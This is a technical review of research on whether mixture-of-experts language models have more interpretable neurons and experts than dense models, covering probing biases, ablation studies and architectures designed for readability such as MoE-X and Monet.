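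## Comparing routed and dense language models for interpretability

The probing results of Herbst and colleagues are the most direct evidence that routing makes a language model's neurons easier to interpret, and they agree with what the toy experiments suggested. But the models compared differ in more than routing, and the probing test gave experts some advantages.

### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

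A researcher may find readable neurons for more concepts in a routed model than in a dense one because of routing, or because the routed model is larger, has better training data, or has more neurons to search. A fair comparison would therefore hold fixed the active parameters, total parameters, training data and number of neurons searched.

A routed model with as many active parameters as a dense model has more parameters in total, so no dense model can match it on both counts. A researcher therefore needs two dense models for the comparison, one with the same number of active parameters as the routed model and one with the same total.

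The open OLMo family comes closest to providing matched routed and dense models. For each token, the routed OLMoE-1B-7B computes 8,192 neurons in each of its 16 layers, the same as the dense OLMo-1B. The dense OLMo-7B has about as many total parameters as OLMoE. However, OLMoE was trained on different data from the dense models, and it has 1,048,576 neurons to search, compared with 131,072 in OLMo-1B and 352,256 in OLMo-7B.

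Researchers can easily search the same number of neurons in both models by taking a random sample from the larger one. But for the training data to match, someone usually has to train both models.

### Probing for single neurons

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a model's activations. In *k-sparse probing*, the probe can use only a few neurons, so its score shows how few are enough. Suppose a layer has one neuron that fires only on digits and another that fires only on number words, and the concept is "number". If 60% of the numbers are digits, a probe using only the first neuron finds that 60% with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.75. With both neurons, F1 rises to 1. A single neuron that fired on all numbers and nothing else would also be enough for a perfect score.

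Herbst and colleagues tested six dense and six routed models on 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX, 20 elements of code, and 10 properties of text, such as whether a token consists only of digits. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it. They then took every dense layer and every expert in turn:

1. For each neuron, find the difference between its average activation on examples of the concept and on other tokens.
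2. Keep the neurons with the largest differences, starting with one and doubling the number up to 64.
3. Train a classifier on 75% of the tokens, using only those neurons, and test it on the rest.

For each concept and number of neurons, the reported score was that of the best layer, which in a routed model was the layer with the best expert.

Experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron, while dense layers usually needed more, so the gap was largest for single neurons. Experts scored higher in all four groups of concepts, and their scores varied less from concept to concept. Mixtral, with an active share of 0.25, scored higher than its dense counterparts but lower than sparser models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B (about 0.06). OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token, so OLMoE's advantage doesn't seem to come from total size alone.

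### How the test favored experts

When probing an expert, Herbst and colleagues used only the tokens that the router had sent to it. This is reasonable, because the expert's neurons have no activation on any other token. But the router may already have done much of the sorting. Suppose an expert receives 450 of the 2,500 numbers in the sample and only 50 of the 2,500 other tokens. If $\pi$ is the share of tokens that are examples of the concept, a probe that always answers "yes" has

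$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

For this expert $\pi=0.9$, so the probe scores 0.95 regardless of the neurons' activations. The same probe would score only 0.67 on the balanced sample for a dense model. The paper mentions no rebalancing after the filter. The problem could be common, because many of the concepts are properties of the token itself, such as consisting only of digits, and routing depends strongly on token identity. A score that comes from the router also stays flat as the probe uses more neurons, so a flat curve could result from either a dedicated neuron or a selective router.

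The filter also leaves out numbers routed to other experts. The expert in this example receives 18% of the numbers in a text, so none of its neurons can detect more than that.

Testing a model with many experts also gives many more chances of a high score, because a single-neuron probe tests one neuron per dense layer or expert. The table gives the number of chances and the number of neurons they came from, calculated from the sizes in the paper's appendix.

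| Model | Active share | Layers or experts probed | Neurons in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | dense | 16 | 0.13 million |
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | 0.35 million |
| Qwen3-4B | dense | 36 | 0.35 million |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | 3.7 million |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.5% | 768 | 2.2 million |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 1.0 million |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 9% | 1,848 | 2.8 million |
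| GLM-4.7-Flash | 6% | 3,055 | 4.7 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6% | 6,144 | 4.7 million |

With this many attempts, luck alone can produce a large gap. After the filter, an average OLMoE expert has about 625 of the 5,000 tokens, and 156 of those are for testing, compared with 1,250 test tokens for a dense layer. Suppose every probe in both models had a true accuracy of 75%. The best of OLMo-7B's 32 probes would typically score about 77.5%, and the best of OLMoE's 1,024 about 86%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 6,144 probes and about 78 test tokens each, the best would score about 91%. Real probes differ in quality, so luck matters less when one expert is clearly the best. Choosing the best expert on a separate set of tokens would remove this effect, but the paper describes only a training set and a test set.

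The trend with active share has the same problem. In the table, models with a lower active share generally also have more experts to probe, so either could explain why sparser models scored higher. The paper reports no control for the number of experts searched. The models also differ in age and training data, and the experts in Mixtral, the least sparse model, may have started as copies of one dense network.

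Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a neuron is monosemantic. The LaTeX examples come from arXiv papers, so if a neuron for superscripts also fired on quantities in recipes, the probe would probably miss that. Balanced samples also understate false alarms. A neuron that fires on 90% of superscripts and 10% of other tokens has an F1 of 0.9 on a balanced sample. If only 1% of tokens in ordinary text are superscripts, the same neuron would produce 90 correct detections and 990 false alarms per 10,000 tokens.

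Researchers could remove most of the experts' advantages by probing a dense model's neurons on the same tokens that each OLMoE expert received. The dense model would have the same mix of examples, the same sample sizes and at least as many attempts. If the experts still did better, the filter and the extra attempts couldn't be the reason. Nobody seems to have published this test or an independent replication of the original.

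### Labels for whole experts

If an expert's neurons each have one meaning and the router sends it only related tokens, the whole expert might have one function that can be described. Herbst and colleagues tested this on about 1,100 experts in OLMoE, ERNIE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They first looked for passages in which an expert had a large effect, measured by its router weight times the length of its output vector. An expert with a weight of 0.2 and an output of length 4 scores 0.8, which is higher than the 0.3 for an expert with a weight of 0.6 and an output of length 0.5.

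A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each expert, based on 20 of the expert's 40 highest-scoring passages and the tokens that the expert's output made more likely. It then used the label to pick out 10 more of the expert's top passages from a set that included 10 from other experts. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8.

One OLMoE expert scored poorly because its label was too narrow. Of the 20 passages, 11 contained "i.e.", so the language model wrote a label about completing abbreviations. But the expert also completed ordinary words, such as "jungle" after "j". The label identified only 3 of the 10 test passages, with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.46.

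These tests cover only the extremes of an expert's activity. The sample of 2 million tokens contained about 62,500 passages of 32 tokens. If an OLMoE expert received an eighth of all tokens at random, it would process at least one token in 98.6% of the passages. The 40 passages used for its label are less than 0.1% of that group. Descriptions by Lasy and colleagues scored only 0.60 on OLMoE when the test passages weren't limited to extremes and fewer of them were positive. An expert can therefore have a recognizable specialty even if most of the tokens it processes fall outside it.

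Herbst and colleagues tested whether the labels predict an expert's effect by writing prompts with a trigger word, which should activate the expert, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the trigger is the "the" before "room" and the target is "room". They used 20 prompts for each of 30 OLMoE experts and ranked all the experts in a layer by their direct contribution to the target's score. An expert's contribution is its router weight times the dot product of its output and the target word's output direction. For example, if the weight is 0.5, the output is $(2,1)$ and the direction is $(1,0.5)$, the contribution is $0.5\times2.5=1.25$.

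On most matched prompts, the labeled expert was among the top eight contributors, often first. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. On control prompts written for other experts, the router didn't select the expert 80% of the time. This isn't evidence of selectivity, because an expert that receives an eighth of all tokens would go unselected on 87.5% of randomly chosen trigger words. The more informative result is that the router consistently selected the expert on matched prompts. The test also didn't switch off any experts or measure effects that pass through later layers.

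Finally, they measured how specialized each expert is. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups of similar tokens and compared how strongly each expert promoted each group with the layer's average. The measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a layer promotes two groups equally and an expert promotes only one of them, the divergence is 0.31; with ten groups instead of two, it is 0.76.

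An expert that closes LaTeX brackets had a divergence score of 0.05 with 10 groups and 0.35 with 5,000, measured on the tokens it promotes. Its score for the tokens it receives never exceeded 0.07, so it takes in many kinds of token and promotes only a few. Herbst and colleagues found a similar rise across the late layers and concluded that experts perform narrow tasks instead of covering broad domains. However, before their correction for sample size, splitting groups into smaller ones can't lower the divergence, so a higher score with more groups isn't surprising. The size of the rise, which was large for the LaTeX expert, is better evidence that experts perform narrow tasks.

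### Comparisons that control the training data

Two groups have trained dense and routed models on the same text. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, trained 19-layer models on 10 billion tokens of scientific text and source code. Their standard MoE model used 38 of 768 experts per token, with eight neurons per expert, and its active computation was within 4% of the dense model's. It predicted text better than the dense model, with a loss of 2.22 compared with 2.45.

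They then tested the individual coordinates of each feed-forward layer's output. A language model described a coordinate from passages on which it was high and rated how well the description fit other such passages. Call this rating $r$, and let $b$ be the rating for a description of some other coordinate. Their score was

$$\frac{r-b}{1-b}$$

This corrects for descriptions so vague that they fit anything.

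| Model | Own description, $r$ | Another coordinate's description, $b$ | Score | Score after a random rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard MoE | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.268 | 0.289 |

The routed model's descriptions fit their own coordinates slightly better but were less specific, so its final score was lower. In both models, the coordinates were about as readable as random directions. This doesn't contradict the probing results, because the coordinates belong to the layer's output, not to the neurons inside experts. Any gain inside the experts could disappear when the layer adds their outputs. Mankash and colleagues scored only one trained copy of each model, but they published both, so other researchers could run the neuron probes on them.

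Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared a routed model and a dense model, each with five layers and the same number of active parameters. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs both models' activations from a single set of features. Each feature has a vector in each model, and the lengths of the two vectors show how much each model uses that feature. They found 3,226 features specific to the dense model, 910 specific to the routed model and 18,940 shared by both.

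Chaudhari and colleagues interpreted this to mean that the routed model has fewer but more specialized features. However, the features specific to the routed model fired more often than the shared ones, which would normally suggest that they are broader, and the researchers hadn't yet examined what the features mean. The criterion was also loose, since a feature counted as specific to one model if its direction in the other was less than 60% as long. The best version of the crosscoder also required some features to have the same direction in both models, although the coordinates of separately trained models need not line up.

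### Tracing features back to experts

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained sparse autoencoders on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. A routed layer adds up its experts' outputs, so they could calculate how much each expert contributed to a feature. If three experts contribute 3.0, 0.8 and 0.2, for example, their shares are 75%, 20% and 5%. Zhuo and colleagues averaged these shares over a large sample and said that an expert *dominates* a feature if its average share is at least 20%.

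In each layer, 57–62% of the features had exactly one dominant expert. The router's weights don't explain this concentration. In layer 30, the highest-weighted expert had 23% of the total weight on average, while the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of its activation. Rare features may exaggerate the result, though, because few experts usually contribute to a feature that fires on only a few tokens.

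Some experts had a clear theme. A language model classified 87% of the features sampled from one expert as being about Java, compared with 2% of features from the other experts. The figure was 78% for a geometry expert and 59% for one on arithmetic and polynomials. But these are selected examples, and expert 72 combined algorithms with exercise and health.

These results seem to conflict with Lasy and colleagues' finding that experts handle many unrelated topics, but the two groups studied different models and different features. Lasy and colleagues looked at features that lead the router to choose an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues looked at features in the expert's output. Neither group compared its results with those from a dense model.

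### Switching experts off

Removing an expert shows whether the model depends on it. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives an example from a model with hundreds of experts per layer. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%.

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested groups of experts in Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model that selects 8 of 128 experts per token. The researchers used routing to choose 16 experts for each of six subjects and recorded their predictions before the experiment. They then blocked each group so that the router had to choose other experts. A group counted as a module if blocking it hurt its own subject more than blocking 16 random experts did, and hurt every other subject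 of the same kind at most a third as much as its own. The table shows the increase in prediction loss.

| Blocked group | Own subject | Own subject, random experts (upper limit) | Worst effect on another subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Math | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

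Arabic, Spanish and math passed on these averages, but only Arabic still passed once the researchers allowed for sampling error. The result for math also depended on the measure. Blocking the math group lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on math problems and by 11 points on a general reasoning test, although both tests were small. When Salomone and colleagues blocked up to 32 of the most widely used experts, accuracy on the general test fell by only about 11 points, so other experts could apparently compensate for much of the loss.

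The method may have understated how specialized the experts are. The paper identifies experts by number and blocks them in every layer, which suggests that each group consists of the same 16 numbers throughout the model. But the same number refers to a different expert in each layer, so a group chosen this way would miss many specialists and include experts with other functions.

Experts also depend on the attention layers before them. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that, in a Qwen model, suppressing one attention head cut the router's average probability for its top four experts by 54%. The model's score, which depends on how highly it ranks the correct answer, fell by 29%. Forcing the router to use a particular expert brought the score to 85% of its original value. If the head was still suppressed, forcing that expert recovered about half of the loss.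 An explanation of the answer would therefore need to include both the expert and the attention head that helped select it.

### Whether mixed experts undo the gain

Lasy and colleagues call expert routing highly polysemantic, and *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites earlier work that also found experts responding to unrelated inputs. If herbs and C preprocessor directives go to the same expert, routing doesn't prevent a neuron in that expert from responding to both.

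Routing still provides extra room when experts mix topics. Suppose text contains 1,000 topics. A layer of OLMo-1B has about 8 neurons for each topic, while a layer of OLMoE has about 66. Each topic could use eight experts and have about eight neurons of its own in each. Every expert would then handle 125 topics, which wouldn't need to be related.

Routed models may not learn to use their extra neurons to separate features. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, each expert dominates an average of 9,170 features but has only 768 neurons, which is about 12 features per neuron. Some of these may be fragments of one feature, because sparse autoencoders can split features. But if even a fraction of them are distinct, many neurons must take part in several. Features from unrelated topics can share neurons with little harm because they seldom interfere with each other. A dense layer also handles all of these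 topics, so experts that mix unrelated topics could weaken the advantage of routing without making their neurons harder to interpret than dense ones.

Mixed meanings in a neuron matter more for some uses than others. If a neuron fires for both herbs and preprocessor directives, someone reading a C program can tell which meaning applies. Related meanings, such as a disease and its treatment, would be harder to separate. But an automatic monitor whose only input is the neuron's activation would be unable to separate even unrelated meanings.

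Researchers could check this directly in OLMoE, which Herbst et al. and Lasy et al. both studied. They could take the neurons that did best in the probes, collect their strongest activations over all the tokens their experts receive, and count how many unrelated topics appear.

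## Designing experts so that their neurons can be read

Ordinary routing limits how many neurons a model computes for each token, but not how many of those fire. Herbst and colleagues still found that neurons in ordinary experts were less polysemantic than neurons in dense models. Several groups have tried to reduce polysemanticity further by changing the experts. A designer can use an activation function that returns exact zeros, send tokens to experts in which few neurons would fire, or build so many experts that each could represent one concept.

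### MoE-X: a wide layer with few firing neurons

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, argue that neurons are easiest to read in a layer that is both wide and sparsely active. A wide layer has enough neurons to represent different features separately, and sparse activity reduces interference between features. An MoE layer already has both properties. Stacking the experts' hidden vectors, each multiplied by its router weight, gives one long vector that is zero for every expert the router didn't select. The layer's output is a single matrix times that vector.

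They first tested the argument on small dense transformers trained to predict the text of chess games. Chess is convenient because the researchers know the true state of the board after every move. Each of the 12 kinds of piece may or may not stand on each of the 64 squares, which gives 768 yes-or-no properties. Yang and colleagues used two scores:

- *Coverage* takes the single neuron that best detects each property, at its best threshold, and averages the F1 scores.
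- *Reconstruction* keeps only neurons that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a property, and measures how well they recover the whole board together.

Widening the feed-forward layers raised coverage to 0.53 in the widest model. A narrower model plus a sparse autoencoder, with about the same total number of parameters, scored 0.45. But a wider layer has more neurons and therefore more chances of a high score, an advantage the routed models also had in the probing tests.

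MoE-X makes two changes to an ordinary MoE. Its experts use ReLU, which makes many of their neurons output exactly zero. Its router estimates how many neurons would fire in each expert and selects the experts with the lowest estimates.

Running every expert to count its firing neurons would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates the count from the experts' weights. Let $\bar w_i$ be the average weight that an expert's neurons give to coordinate $i$ of the token's vector, and $s_i^2$ the variance of those weights. If the weights follow a bell curve, so do the neurons' inputs, and an expert with $m$ neurons should have about

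$$m\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \mu=\sum_i \bar w_i x_i,\qquad \sigma^2=\sum_i s_i^2x_i^2$$

firing neurons, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. The router's score is $1-2\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, which is highest when the fewest neurons should fire. Here are three experts with 2,048 neurons each and invented values of $\mu/\sigma$:

| Expert | $\mu/\sigma$ | Expected firing neurons | Score | Selected |
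| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −1.5 | 137 | 0.87 | yes |
| B | −1.0 | 325 | 0.68 | yes |
| C | 0 | 1,024 | 0 | no |

The averages and variances don't depend on the token, so each new token needs only two short sums per expert. The estimate also works well in practice, with a correlation stronger than −0.95 between the router's scores and the actual number of firing neurons. This router has no weights of its own, so training raises an expert's score for a token by changing the expert's weights, which makes fewer of its neurons fire.

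### Which change made the difference

The chess models had eight layers. The routed models used two of eight experts per token, so each token used 4,096 neurons per layer, the same number as in the dense models. GELU, in the table, is a smooth function similar to SiLU that rarely returns exactly zero.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
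| Ordinary MoE, GELU | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE with the new router only | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| MoE with ReLU only | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Neither change affected coverage much, which was already 0.424 in the ordinary MoE. For reconstruction, ReLU alone provided about 90% of the improvement over the ordinary MoE. The new router cut the number of firing neurons from about 313 to 166 per token but raised reconstruction by only 0.011. In the dense model, switching to ReLU lowered both scores. Having fewer neurons fire therefore doesn't reliably make neurons more readable, even by this group's own measures.

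The training method also affected the result. Yang and colleagues started MoE-X from the weights of a trained dense model and then trained it further. This version had clearly better reconstruction than a dense model that also received extra training, which scored 0.674 and is a fairer baseline than the one in the table. When they trained MoE-X from scratch, it scored only 0.657, slightly below that baseline. One reason may be that each expert learns from only a quarter of the tokens, so experts trained from scratch get much less training than a dense layer.

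### MoE-X on ordinary text

Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on web text, along with dense models with the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Model | Active parameters | Perplexity, OpenWebText | Perplexity, LAMBADA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 22.8 | 32.7 |
| GPT-2 Small, run through a sparse autoencoder | – | 31.6 | 38.2 |
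| Ordinary MoE, small | 180 million | 18.4 | 27.6 |
| MoE-X Small | 180 million | 19.4 | 28.1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 354 million | 17.2 | 24.3 |
| Ordinary MoE, medium | 555 million | 15.4 | 20.8 |
| MoE-X Medium | 555 million | 14.8 | 21.3 |

MoE-X predicted text better than the GPT-2 model of the same nominal size, but it used 45–57% more parameters per token, so the comparison is weak evidence about the design. The ordinary MoE, which is a better match, outperformed MoE-X in five of eight comparisons across four datasets, mostly by small margins, so the design changes seem to worsen prediction only slightly.

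In the readability test, a language model described each of 1,000 randomly chosen neurons, using passages that activated it. A second model then used the description to judge which of 200 new passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, and these were drawn evenly from weak to strong activations, which makes the test harder than one that uses only the strongest. One neuron responded to times of day, such as "evening", and another to abbreviations with dots, such as "e.g.".

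Yang and colleagues claim that MoE-X is more interpretable than a sparse autoencoder, but MoE-X Small only matched the autoencoder, while the larger MoE-X Medium beat it. The autoencoder was trained on GPT-2 Small, which has less than a quarter of MoE-X Medium's active parameters. An autoencoder trained on a model of similar size to MoE-X Medium might have scored higher too. The firmer advantage of MoE-X is that its neurons are part of the model, so reading them doesn't require replacing the model's activations with an approximation. That replacement raised GPT-2 Small's perplexity from 22.8 to 31.6.

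### Monet: a quarter of a million experts from 1,024 parts

If one expert has to handle hundreds of topics, making its neurons sparse may not be enough. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, instead gave each layer 262,144 experts. (This is a different group from the Park and colleagues who deleted neurons from Qwen3.5.)

Separate experts would take far too much memory. In Monet's 1.4-billion-parameter model, each expert has 16 neurons and 65,536 weights, so 262,144 of them would need 17 billion weights per layer. Monet instead stores 512 bottom halves, which compute neurons from the token's vector, and 512 top halves, which turn those neurons into an output. Any bottom half can go with any top half:

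$$E_{ij}(x)=V_j\,\sigma(U_i\,x)$$

Here $U_i$ is a bottom half, $V_j$ is a top half, and $\sigma$ is the activation function; the formula omits the small bias terms. The $512\times512$ pairs give 262,144 experts from only 34 million weights. The router scores the two sets of halves separately, and an expert's routing weight is the product of its two scores. A second version of Monet, which divides experts into left and right halves instead, did better on benchmarks.

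Monet's layer has $512\times16=8{,}192$ different neurons, no more than many dense layers in similar models have. The paper's code computes all of them for every token and then multiplies most by zero, because picking out separate neurons for each token would be slow. Monet therefore doesn't limit how many neurons are computed per token.

Each neuron also belongs to 512 experts, one for every top half, so a neuron could be polysemantic even if every expert represented one concept. This may be why Monet did worse than the ordinary dense model in Yang and colleagues' chess tests, where its coverage was 0.28–0.31. The researchers suspect that the shared parts prevent the experts from working independently. However, the chess tests score neurons, while Monet was designed to make its experts readable.

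Some experts have a clear theme. One responded most strongly to names of U.S. states, whether written in full ("Nevada") or abbreviated ("Va."). Another responded to "Bay" in names like "Bay Area", and a third to the same letters in "Bayesian", so those two experts seem to distinguish meanings and not just tokens. But these are selected examples, ranked by the strongest activations, and the "Bay Area" expert also responded to "Water" in "South Florida Water Management District". Park and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured the quality of expert descriptions quantitatively.

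### What happens when Monet loses a subject's experts

The removal experiments are better evidence. Park and colleagues assigned an expert to one of 14 academic subjects if the router used it at least twice as much for that subject as for any other. About a third of the experts met this threshold. The researchers then removed one subject's experts at a time, on average 2.2% of the total, and tested the model on MMLU.

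Removing a subject's experts lowered accuracy on that subject by an average of 2.7 percentage points and on the others by 0.2 points. The largest drop was 5.5 points, in chemistry, and the drop in law was only 0.8. These drops look small partly because the model scored only about 35% overall before the removal, and guessing gives 25%. A loss of 2.7 points is about a quarter of the model's margin over guessing.

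Removing neurons from a dense model was much less selective. Removing its history neurons lowered its biology score by 8.0 points, more than removing its biology neurons did. But the researchers removed about 6% of the dense model's neurons for each subject, so some of the extra damage may come from removing more neurons.

The effect was larger for programming languages in a version of Monet trained on code. Removing its Python experts lowered the share of Python problems it solved in at least one of 100 attempts by 31 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for five other languages. In one case, the altered model continued a Python function with a shell script. Monet's experts can thus be specific enough that removing them eliminates one skill and leaves similar ones mostly intact, which rarely happened in the blocking experiments on Command A+.

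### Giving each expert its own output

Even if the experts are easy to read, an ordinary layer mixes their outputs by adding them up. Mankash and colleagues designed *Mixture of Wide Experts* to prevent this mixing. Each of its 768 experts reads the token's whole vector but writes a single number to its own output coordinate. When 38 experts are selected, the other 730 coordinates receive nothing from that layer.

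The new model's coordinates scored 0.523 on the readability measure described earlier, well above both the dense model and the standard MoE. After a random rotation the score was only 0.384, so the advantage depends on the model's own coordinates. A sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model's output scored a similar 0.489. The new model's advantage over the standard MoE came entirely from more specific descriptions. These descriptions fit their own coordinates slightly less well than the standard MoE's did, but their average fit to other coordinates was only 0.16, compared with 0.50 for the standard MoE.

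The coordinates also affect predictions. After "A right angle is 90", the model gave "degrees" a probability of 71.5%. Zeroing four coordinates with labels about numbers and measurement lowered the word's raw score by 1.79, while 95% of random sets of four from the same layers lowered it by less than 0.15. The probability fell only to 67.0%, so the model must also have had other ways of predicting the word.

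This design makes the experts' outputs readable, but not necessarily their neurons. Each expert sums eight neurons to produce its number, and those neurons can still be polysemantic. Attention and other layers also write to the same coordinates of the residual stream, so the separation holds only for one layer's contribution. All the readability scores come from a single language model.

### Converting a model that already exists

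All of these designs require training a model. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, replace layers of finished dense models with a *Mixture of Decoders*, trained to imitate the original layer. It computes all the usual neurons and then lets a few experts rescale the result:

$$y=(C^{\top}a)\odot(D^{\top}z)$$

Here $z$ holds the neurons' activations and $D$ turns them into a basic output. The vector $a$ holds the experts' weights, nearly all of which are zero, and each row of $C$ is one expert's set of scaling factors. If the basic output is $(2,3)$ and the active experts' combined factors are $(1,2)$, the layer returns $(2,6)$.

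The usual alternative is a transcoder, a wide replacement layer in which only a few neurons may fire. This restricts the outputs a transcoder can produce, while a Mixture of Decoders can still use every neuron. Oldfield and colleagues found that Mixture of Decoders layers preserved the original model's predictions better than transcoders at every level of sparsity they tested. The two did about equally well on tests of whether single units detect known concepts or steer the text in a consistent direction. The readable units in a Mixture of Decoders are again experts, since its neurons stay as densely active as before.

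### Price and scale

| Design | What becomes easier to read | Largest model | Training text | Main price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MoE-X | Neurons | 555 million active parameters, about 1.8 billion in total | 33 billion tokens | Best results need a trained dense model to start from |
| Monet | Experts | 4.1 billion parameters | 100 billion tokens | Benchmark average 0.9–1.7 points below a dense model |
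| Mixture of Wide Experts | Output coordinates | 274 million parameters | 10 billion tokens | Loss of 2.42, compared with 2.22 for a standard MoE |
| Mixture of Decoders | Experts | Layers of a 3-billion-parameter model | 480 million tokens | Replacement layer about eight times as large |

*The price for Monet is for the better version of its largest model. The total for MoE-X and the size ratio for Mixture of Decoders follow from the layer sizes in the papers.*

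One objection to designing for readability is that it takes more experts than a developer would choose for performance. This doesn't apply to MoE-X, which has only eight. It doesn't explain the higher loss of Mixture of Wide Experts either. The standard MoE had just as many experts of the same size, and it predicted text better. The loss came from restricting what each expert could write. (The standard MoE did have a third more parameters and used 3% more computation.)

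The objection is stronger for Monet. An ordinary router would need about 537 million multiplications per token to score 262,144 experts, 16 times as many as the layer itself uses. Scoring the experts' halves separately takes about 8 million. Even so, the 1.4-billion-parameter Monet uses 8% more computation than a comparable dense model, or 29% more if each layer has its own router instead of every four layers sharing one.

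That computation also yields less performance than it does with ordinary routing. Park and colleagues list average benchmark scores of 50.2% for OLMoE and 47.8% for this Monet model, each after 100 billion training tokens. OLMoE uses slightly fewer parameters per token but has 6.9 billion in total, because it skips the experts its router doesn't select. The two models had different training data, so the gap doesn't precisely measure how much Monet's design reduces performance. Nobody seems to have varied the number of experts at a fixed training budget to find where readability starts to reduce performance.

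No frontier developer is known to have adopted any of these designs. The published descriptions of DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 don't include them, and several leading developers don't publish their architectures. Both models have hundreds of experts per layer, but each expert has thousands of neurons, compared with at most 24 in each of Monet's.

The easiest change to adopt would be ReLU experts, which provided most of MoE-X's improvement in reconstruction and work with an ordinary router. Luo and colleagues' dense models did about equally well on benchmarks with ReLU and SiLU, so switching to ReLU might reduce performance only slightly. But the readability gain from ReLU was found in eight-layer chess models initialized from a trained dense model, and it is still unknown whether it would hold in a large routed language model.
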